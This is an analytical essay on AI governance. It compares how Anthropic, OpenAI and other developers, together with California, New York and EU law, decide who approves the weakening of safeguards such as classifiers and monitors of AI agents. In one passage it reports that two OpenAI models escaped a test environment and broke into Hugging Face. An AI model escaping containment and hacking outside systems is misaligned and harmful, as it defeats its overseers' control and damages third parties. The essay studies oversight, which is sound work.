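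| Developer and text | Who approves a release | Who approves a weaker safeguard | Who approves a change to the framework | Who learns of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two officers, who re-approve required safeguards at least yearly | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Board and LTBT before the company goes ahead; the public before a framework change takes effect |
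| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and LTBT if the case rests largely on competitors' risks | No separate approval | Board, after consulting the LTBT | Board and LTBT after the officers approve a Risk Report; the public generally in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 and agreements of October 2025 | CEO or a delegate, on an internal group's advice; a board committee can halt the release | CEO or a delegate; the committee can order mitigations, but OpenAI does not need its consent | CEO or a delegate, on the same group's advice | The committee when it asks for reports; the public if OpenAI lowers safeguards because of a rival |
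| Google DeepMind (2025) | A corporate governance body, after reviewing a safety case | The same body, for "material updates" to the safety case | No named approver | Governments, if the company finds a serious unmitigated risk |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No separate approval | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it | The public, where appropriate, when the change takes effect |
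| Meta (February 2025) | A leadership team | No separate approval | No named approver | No set timetable |
| xAI (August 2025) | No named approver | No separate approval | No named approver | No set timetable |

Nearly all safety frameworks specify who approves a release, but most don't specify who approves weakening a safeguard. In practice, that probably leaves the decision with whoever runs the system.

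### Anthropic's rules before and after the 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard if it could not rule out that a model had a certain dangerous capability. The standard called for protections against misuse of the model, theft of its weights, or both. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections met the standard. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether they agreed and whether to release the model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

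This was only notice, since the policy gave neither body a right to refuse. But the notice came before the model was released, and a board that disliked what it read could still pressure the CEO.

Version 2.2 also required the officers to revisit and re-approve existing safeguards at least once a year. If they did not, it seems the company had to restrict the model, because that was the rule whenever it could not show that its safeguards met the standard. The text does not mention the yearly renewal when it sets out this consequence, though, so somebody could have argued for a grace period. The main weakness was that the same people gave and renewed the approval.

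Anthropic replaced these rules in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped its pledge to pause development, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic has amended the text four times since. Its policy page, as updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as current.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and some internal ones, describes their safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify it. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it, make the final decision on any release plans that follow from it, and "promptly" share the decision with the board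 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The same two officers made the decision under the earlier version, but the company informed the board and the trust before it acted, rather than after the officers had approved.

Anthropic does not have to issue a Risk Report with each release, but if it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For an internal model with significantly greater risks, it has 30 days after recognising those risks to do so. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether internal releases since the last one still seem reasonable. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment, so a good deal of checking evidently happens outside the steps that the policy lists.

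Anthropic has no separate approval step for loosening a safeguard. Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to the description or to track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. It also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but this does not cover temporary changes.

The public may not learn that a safeguard was relaxed until almost seven months later. A Risk Report describes the company as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose one report has a coverage date of 1 March and comes out on 31 March, and the next comes out on 30 September. If staff relax a monitor on 2 March, the public may first read about it in the September report. With reports every three months, the longest wait is about four months. The LTBT may hear sooner,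 because Anthropic must brief it regularly on developments, including safeguards, but the policy sets no dates for these briefings.

Someone also has to decide whether a change is noteworthy. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy and approves "relevant" release decisions. An officer who reads the approval duty broadly might treat loosening an important classifier as a release decision and insist on approving it. The officer could just as easily read the duty narrowly, in which case the platform team can make the change without the officer's approval, and the drafters of the next report decide whether to mention it.

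The August report's appendix on internal monitoring covers both after-the-fact scanning and classifiers that block actions. The appendix may matter more than the risk estimates for the withdrawal of safeguards, because outsiders can compare its description with the next report's.

### A promise to stay "equally or more robust"

Anthropic makes its firmest promise about chemical and biological weapons. It promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users who get exemptions, and security controls. The details may change, but Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures over time". For models that could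 replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses.

Taken literally, this promise is stricter than a veto over withdrawal, because nobody at the company may consent to a weaker set of protections without changing the policy. Engineers may swap one filter for another if the set as a whole stays as strong. But version 3.4 doesn't name anyone to judge robustness. Suppose the existing classifier blocks 99% of dangerous test requests, and a replacement that uses less computing power blocks 98.5% but also catches a new kind of trick prompt that the old one misses. Whether the swap keeps the promise depends on how common the new trick is among real attackers. The team that wants to save computing power will probably have an opinion about how common it is, and may well be the team that holds the data.

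Monitoring of the company's own AI agents, the safeguard in the logging example, has no such floor. To deal with models that might sabotage its work, Anthropic promises to describe its monitoring practices in Risk Reports. For when AI dramatically speeds up AI research, it plans an "eyes on everything" state, with logs of all critical development work and AI systems that search them for trouble. This would be a far larger version of the invented company's logger. But Anthropic does not promise in the policy to keep the logging as strong as it has been. It tracks such work in a separate plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it cannot reach it.

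Ordinary engineering rules may cover some of what the framework leaves out. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic described mandatory code review for production systems and security team review of infrastructure changes. Under such rules, an engineer cannot disable a control alone. But code reviewers mostly check that a change works and that the right person asked for it, so a well-written request to retire a monitor, with a manager's name on it, would probably pass.

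Changing the policy itself takes more people. Under both version 2.2 and version 3.4, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the LTBT. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to update the public text before a change took effect, but version 3.4 only commits it to doing so "prior to or on" the effective date. Anthropic can therefore change the policy without advance notice, which leaves no time for the short comment period that Cotton-Barratt suggested.

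Version 3.4 also narrowed who inside the company sees the full evidence. Anthropic previously had to give unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to give them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Its reason is that some information is both relevant to the risk and highly sensitive, especially as the company grows. This is fair, but employees are also the people most likely to notice that a safeguard has become weaker than the report describes. They can report this anonymously, and if Anthropic confirms a breach of the policy with a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board.

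A pause on releases is also a safeguard, and it raises the same issue in reverse. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 lets Anthropic pause whenever it sees fit. It requires no one beyond the usual two officers to agree before releases resume, unless the case for resuming relies on claims about competitors.

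### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can stop

That exception gives the LTBT its only real veto under the safety policy. A "marginal risk analysis" is an argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to move forward, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

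The trust's veto therefore depends on which argument the officers use. If they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, they do not need the trust's approval, even if they are wrong. Version 3.4 does not name who decides whether the marginal argument was major or minor, so the question presumably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for interpreting the rules. The trust could object to that officer's interpretation.

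The trust's powers over external review, which Anthropic added in version 3.2, are easier to use. The trust can ask for a review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. A review is also compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The CEO, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide alone that the redactions are significant. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, one approval out of four is enough, which makes sense when missing a problem is worse than holding an unnecessary review.

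The other condition is narrower. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes both documents and points out that both can be true. Compulsory review applies to models, so a finding about the company as a whole may not trigger it.

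All these powers are in a policy that the board can amend after merely consulting the trust, so the trust can lose its veto without consenting.

The trust's powers as a shareholder are more secure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares in November, the trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. That stock has no vote on other matters that go to shareholders generally, on which the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees do not approve individual changes to filters.

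The trust influences safeguards through the board, where it fills four of the seven seats. The board must approve any change to the safety policy, so the trust's four directors could vote down a weaker policy if they all opposed it.

Even this majority is not fully secure. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying a TechCrunch article, says that for one designated seat of the four, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate, or its decision to remove the director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. If the employees side against the trust, it is left with three dependable seats, the same number as the founders elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and adds that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general and not for AI safety.

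Vacancies can also weaken the trust's directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was empty in October 2026, which left three directors on each side, and the rules before the listing let the CEO break a tie. The trust's directors could not then have blocked a policy change that the CEO favoured if the other three directors all supported it.

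Some accounts credit the trust with more power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can stop company decisions. This fits the veto over marginal-risk arguments, and perhaps the trust's indirect influence through directors, but as a general description it is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. An earlier account, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, mentions a right to advance notice of certain key board actions. Notice would help the trustees prepare an objection but would not stop the action, and an engineer's decision to relax a monitor would hardly count as a key board action.

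Choosing directors is also a slow way to influence safeguards, whereas the manager in the logging example can act in an afternoon. The trustees can remove a director who keeps approving weaker safeguards, and over some years this might change how the whole company behaves.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) assigns a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff to review a model's tests and safeguards and recommend what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Changes to the framework follow the same route, so management can make them without the board vote that Anthropic requires. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

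The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) controlled by a nonprofit foundation. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who both obtained conditions. Under Delaware's statement of no objection, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

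On paper, the OpenAI committee's veto is broader than the LTBT's, because the committee can stop any release, whatever argument the officers rely on. OpenAI also made these commitments to public officials, so it cannot quietly edit them as it could edit a safety framework.

However, OpenAI does not need the committee's consent to withdraw a safeguard. The committee can require safeguards, so it could presumably order the company to keep one that management wants to drop, or to restore one already gone. But it first has to find out about the withdrawal, as in the example of the missed email. This matters little for releases, because hardly any committee member could miss the launch of a flagship model, but they could more easily miss a change to a classifier's threshold.

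OpenAI could close most of this gap without giving the committee a new power, by notifying it about a week before weakening any safeguard that supported a release. The committee could then veto any such change it opposed by using its existing authority to require safeguards.

A body that has a drastic power may not use it, and OpenAI's history is discouraging. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving the board. A committee that considers halting a major release will know this story. Ordering the company to leave a monitor on is a much smaller step, so that power may be more usable.

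### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to a general rule for withdrawing safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a critical capability level becomes generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Dropping a classifier that the safety case relied on seems to be one of the "material updates" that must go back for review. The framework leaves that judgment to the company.

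Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the release decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, who weigh a model's benefits against its remaining risk and may delegate the decision. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. Insiders conduct both reviews in advance, and neither review covers narrowing a filter after release.

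Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) lets a leadership team request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and the table's column on weaker safeguards mostly does not apply to those. Anybody who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, and Meta cannot reverse this. Anthropic similarly warned that its own ASL-3 tests might be impossible to pass if it released the weights, because users could so easily remove the protections through further training. Since releasing the weights lets every user withdraw some of the safeguards, a veto is useful only before the release.

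xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) named no approver for releases, though the company planned to make particular people responsible for particular risks. It relied more on numbers, such as a requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. A numerical limit has one advantage over a named official. Anybody with access can rerun the test after a change to a filter and see whether the system still passes. It also has an obvious gap, since a filter could go from letting through 1 request in 1,000 to letting through 1 in 25 without breaking the limit.

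### Rivals as a reason to loosen

Several frameworks also contain clauses that allow the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor takes certain actions.

In footnote 17 of version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote belonged to the rule on policy changes, so lowering the safeguards would presumably have needed the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

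OpenAI's clause, in its April 2025 framework, is narrower than Anthropic's in most respects. It applies only if a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must rigorously confirm this. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's clause allowed it to act on a forecast and did not commit it to staying more protective than the rival.

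The floor matters when several companies have similar clauses. Suppose two careful developers hold their protections at 10 on some scale, and a third releases a comparable model at 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each of the two may drop to just above 4. They can't push each other lower, because each must stay above the rival it points to. Without the floor, all three could end at 4 or below, and each could truthfully claim that its contribution was small. But even with the floor, the least careful developer sets the minimum for everyone. Aarne and Petrie worry that the most risk-tolerant approver can block new restrictions on chips. Here, the most risk-tolerant company can give its rivals grounds to loosen existing safeguards, without having a vote.

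Other companies' frameworks also depend on what competitors do, though less visibly. Under an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, the company's adoption of its protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model would enable the same attack, Meta's no longer does so uniquely, and the condition for the strictest measures may no longer be met, even though no one has decided to withdraw them.

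Anthropic turned its clause around in 2026. Under version 2.2 the company owed strong safeguards by default, and a reckless rival could release it from the duty. Appendix A of version 3.4 lists the situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a duty:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed. The duty ends once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
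- It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments of that kind. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does.
- It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to match the result, but need not delay anything.

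Companies usually know little about each other's security controls or unreleased models. Without evidence about rivals, the safeguards stayed in place under footnote 17, but under Appendix A Anthropic now has no duty to delay.

The second situation is especially hard to establish because of the word "all". Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, all of them are careful, and the chance of getting strong evidence of this is 70% for each, independently. The chance of getting strong evidence about all four is then 0.7⁴, or 24%. If even one company is too secretive to provide such evidence, the duty does not arise. The first situation is also hard to establish, because developers of similar strength tend to follow each other within months, so clear evidence that nobody is close would be rare.

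Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It describes the commitments as limited, expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least protected developers will determine the pace of development and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. This is a reasonable worry about duties that bind one company alone, but a weaker argument for reporting changes to existing safeguards only afterwards, since asking the board before switching off a classifier would rarely make a company fall behind its competitors.

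GovAI raised the concern that other developers would treat version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. The clauses above would make that easier, because once one company lowers its safeguards in response to a rival, a third company can cite that change as grounds for lowering its own.

Under the current policy, however, an argument that points to competitors triggers review by the board and the LTBT. If the officers apply this rule in good faith, the reasoning most likely to start a downward spiral gets the policy's closest review, including by the LTBT, whose members have no financial stake in the result, according to the prospectus.

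### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, outsiders have also had a closer view of what happens between reports. For example, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

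METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date to which its judgment applied. The process builds in some delay. Under version 3.4, the officers approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the LTBT. An external reviewer receives it within a week of when they do, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the LTBT see the report, and may require this later.

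In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the METR staff's reports, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company accepts embedded evaluators on its own but wants its other proposals for slowing development to apply to the whole industry.

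OpenAI made a similar announcement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Like bank examiners, the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have access, but they lack an examiner's authority. An examiner's agency can order a bank to stop what it is doing. The evaluators have the right to look and to publish, but the companies have not given them the power to delay a release or keep a monitor running. If they object to withdrawing a safeguard, they can try to persuade the staff or tell the public.

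That could still shorten the seven-month wait considerably. An evaluator who sees a monitor switched off in March might publish in April, when restoring it could still prevent some harm, and a manager who expects this may decide to ask for approval first. How often this works depends on what the evaluators are there to study. Someone brought in to study how far AI speeds up research may never come across a change to the biology filters. The evaluators' access is itself a safeguard that Anthropic can withdraw, and version 3.4 has no rule about who would have to agree first.

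## What AI laws require when safeguards or safety frameworks change

Legislators could impose a rule about who must agree before a company withdraws a safeguard, if the company has no such rule itself. California and New York have passed laws about safety frameworks. The European Union has its AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the Act. Most of the resulting duties leave the decision to the developer and specify when it must tell somebody.

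| Law | Event | What the developer must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | It releases a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report before or at release | Simultaneous disclosure |
| California, SB 53 | It makes a material change to its safety framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Later disclosure |
| California, SB 53 | It assesses the risks of using its models internally | Send the state a summary, normally every three months | Later disclosure |
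| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same three events | Much the same as in California | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice | It updates its framework | Send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog | Later disclosure |
| EU Code of Practice | It deliberately changes a released model in a way that undermines its case for the model's safety | Redo the risk assessment before offering the changed model | Prior review, by the developer |
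| EU AI Act | It substantially modifies a high-risk system | Complete a new conformity assessment | Prior review, often by the developer |

### California's duty to obey a text the developer can rewrite

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Publishing a framework was previously voluntary. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the state's Attorney General can sue.

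When a developer releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. No official has to approve the report or the release. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* is looser about framework changes, giving the developer 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text and the reasons for the change.

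Suppose SB 53 covers the company with the AI agents, and the company's framework contains the sentence "Log all agent actions". If the manager switches off the logger while that sentence is in effect, the company has broken its framework and the Attorney General can seek a penalty. If the company first changes the sentence to "log agent actions where appropriate", switching off the logger is probably lawful. The company must publish a justification for the change within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to convince anyone. If the framework never mentioned logging, the company doesn't have to announce that it switched off the logger.

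The duty to comply therefore stops the manager from acting alone against the written rule and forces the company to rewrite the rule openly. But it also encourages developers to write vague frameworks that promise less, because these are harder to violate. Karnofsky has the same worry about ambitious commitments, and here breaking them also carries a legal penalty. At $1 million, that penalty is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer in this group, so bad publicity probably deters more.

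Three parts of the text leave developers a good deal of room:

- SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", as Zhu points out.
- It doesn't specify whether a new framework governs from the day the company adopts it or the day the public can read it. On the first reading, a company could operate for a month under rules that outsiders have not seen, while its website still showed stricter ones. The Attorney General might argue that the old page was a misleading statement about compliance, which SB 53 forbids, but the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.
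- The developer's own framework has to explain when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Retraining a model to refuse fewer requests might qualify. Removing a separate classifier that screens its answers probably would not, because the statute defines a frontier model by its training, and the classifier is a different system.

Companies have to disclose even less to the public about internal use. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for agents that only its own engineers use. It must send summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests. State officials might learn from a summary that the company has removed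 a monitor, if its assessment covers the monitor.

Employees might alert the authorities sooner. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who sees the logger switched off in breach of the framework can use either route. If the company rewrote the framework first, there may be no violation to report, and the engineer must instead have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

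A developer also has some choice over which document the law covers. Besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, first issued in December 2025. Zhu notes that the framework's promise to publish updates with justifications within 30 days follows SB 53 almost word for word. If SB 53 covers only this framework, Anthropic could weaken a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the 30-day duty. Anthropic does update the two documents together to some extent. It revised the risk tiers in the compliance framework on 2 March 2026, six days after it issued version 3.0 of the policy.

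SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required safety protocols before training began and yearly audits by independent assessors. An auditor could not have vetoed the withdrawal of a safeguard either, but might have noticed that a safeguard in the protocol was no longer running.

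### The first disputes under SB 53

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new coding model, the first that the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

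The dispute is about one phrase. OpenAI wrote in the system card that its framework was "ambiguous" and could be read to mean that High cyber capability alone was enough to require these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant that they were necessary only when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

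OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that its monitoring of internal use worked after the fact and would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report that the framework describes. Under the broad reading, OpenAI therefore fell short of a required safeguard. Under the narrower reading, the requirement depended on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no robust test. OpenAI told Nolan that its substitute tests, and the judgment of its internal experts, showed no such autonomy.

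Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He also remarked that OpenAI had not updated its plan before the release. OpenAI could have narrowed the sentence on 4 February, released the model without the safeguards the next day, and published the new text as late as 6 March. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting a voluntary plan and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

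The law requires even less of a developer that reinterprets its framework than of one that rewrites it. If the sentence always had the narrower meaning, OpenAI did not modify its framework and did not have to justify a change. The company did disclose its reading on the day of release, sooner than SB 53 would have required it to disclose a rewrite. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it remains unclear how much room a developer has to interpret its own promises.

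In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, which Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, calls a mistake. The hack was probably excluded because the law defines a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If SB 53 did not cover the hack, the investigation presumably rests at least partly on other laws.

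OpenAI then asked California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A developer can withdraw monitoring that it promised only in its own framework, but if a statute required the monitoring, only the legislature could remove that requirement. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", the sort of burden that later tempts a company to loosen them. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost hurts smaller rivals more, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the request.

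### New York's version

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter than the final law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it banned deploying any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban might have covered withdrawing safeguards, because a model that is reasonably safe with its filters on can become unreasonably dangerous without them. A court would have had to decide whether continuing to offer the model counted as deploying it.

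In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that bring the Act close to California's disclosure rules and take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must comply with a published framework and have 30 days to publish and justify any material modification, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law on the same themes.

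New York's law differs from California's mainly in its regulator. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which has supervised banks' cybersecurity for almost a decade, broad power to make rules and a new AI office, which large developers pay for. California gave no agency comparable power. New York's regulator could presumably define a "material modification", and perhaps specify that withdrawing a safeguard named in a framework always counts as one. Developers also need its agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months, whereas California lets them set their own schedule.

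These powers might matter more than the higher fines, which reach $3 million for repeat violations. But a rule requiring the department's consent before a framework changes would be hard to reconcile with a statute that allows 30 days after the change to publish it.

### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice dates from July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories assess their frameworks at least once a year. According to Zhu, they must explain in a changelog how and why each update changed the framework, and send the update within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This deadline is much shorter than California's 30 days, but the update goes to a regulator rather than the public.

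For models already on the market, the safety chapter comes closer to requiring prior review. Before release, the developer writes a report that explains why the model's severe risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the developer later has reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the justification, it must update the report. If the cause is the developer's deliberate change to the model, it must repeat the risk assessment and finish the update before offering the changed model.

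This follows the logic of Clymer and colleagues' safety case. However, the Code's examples cover new capabilities, added tools, changed uses, incidents and better test methods, but not the withdrawal of a safeguard. A developer could argue that turning off an external classifier changes the product around the model, not the model itself. A critic could reply that the justification relied on the whole set of protections, so removing one undermines the justification even if that protection was outside the model. The developer could settle the matter by listing "the output classifier is off" among the conditions that void its justification, but it has little reason to restrict itself this way.

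Even under the stricter reading, the developer carries out the assessment. The AI Office receives the updated report but does not have to approve it.

The AI Act is clearer about high-risk systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, lending or marking exams. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

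Under the Act, removing a safeguard counts as a substantial modification when the system needed the safeguard to comply and the provider had not planned the removal. For example, a system that ranks job applicants might keep a log and let a recruiter override the ranking. The Act requires both logging and human oversight, so an unplanned removal of the override would affect compliance and require a new assessment, which the system would presumably fail. If the system also runs a second scan for bias that goes beyond what the Act requires, removing that scan may not affect compliance. In that case the provider needs no new assessment, even if applicants are worse off.

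A customer can also trigger the rule. An employer that buys the system and then disables the override takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment. If the employer only reassigns the trained staff who used the override, it has not modified the system, though it may breach a separate duty to assign competent people to oversight. The Act therefore covers a budget cut that leaves the override without trained staff, which a ban on "removing" a safeguard would miss. However, it treats the cut as a breach to be punished afterwards and does not require prior review.

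For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The procedure applies to systems for particular uses, not to general-purpose models as such, so a developer that relaxes its chatbot's filters would not ordinarily need an assessment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, some to as late as August 2028.

The EU has more power than the other jurisdictions to act after a developer withdraws a safeguard. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Under Article 93 of the Act, it can also request that a provider adopt measures against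 a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It could therefore press a developer to restore a filter and fine it for refusing. But the Commission, like OpenAI's safety committee, must first find out about the withdrawal.

### A federal safeguard that ended in a day

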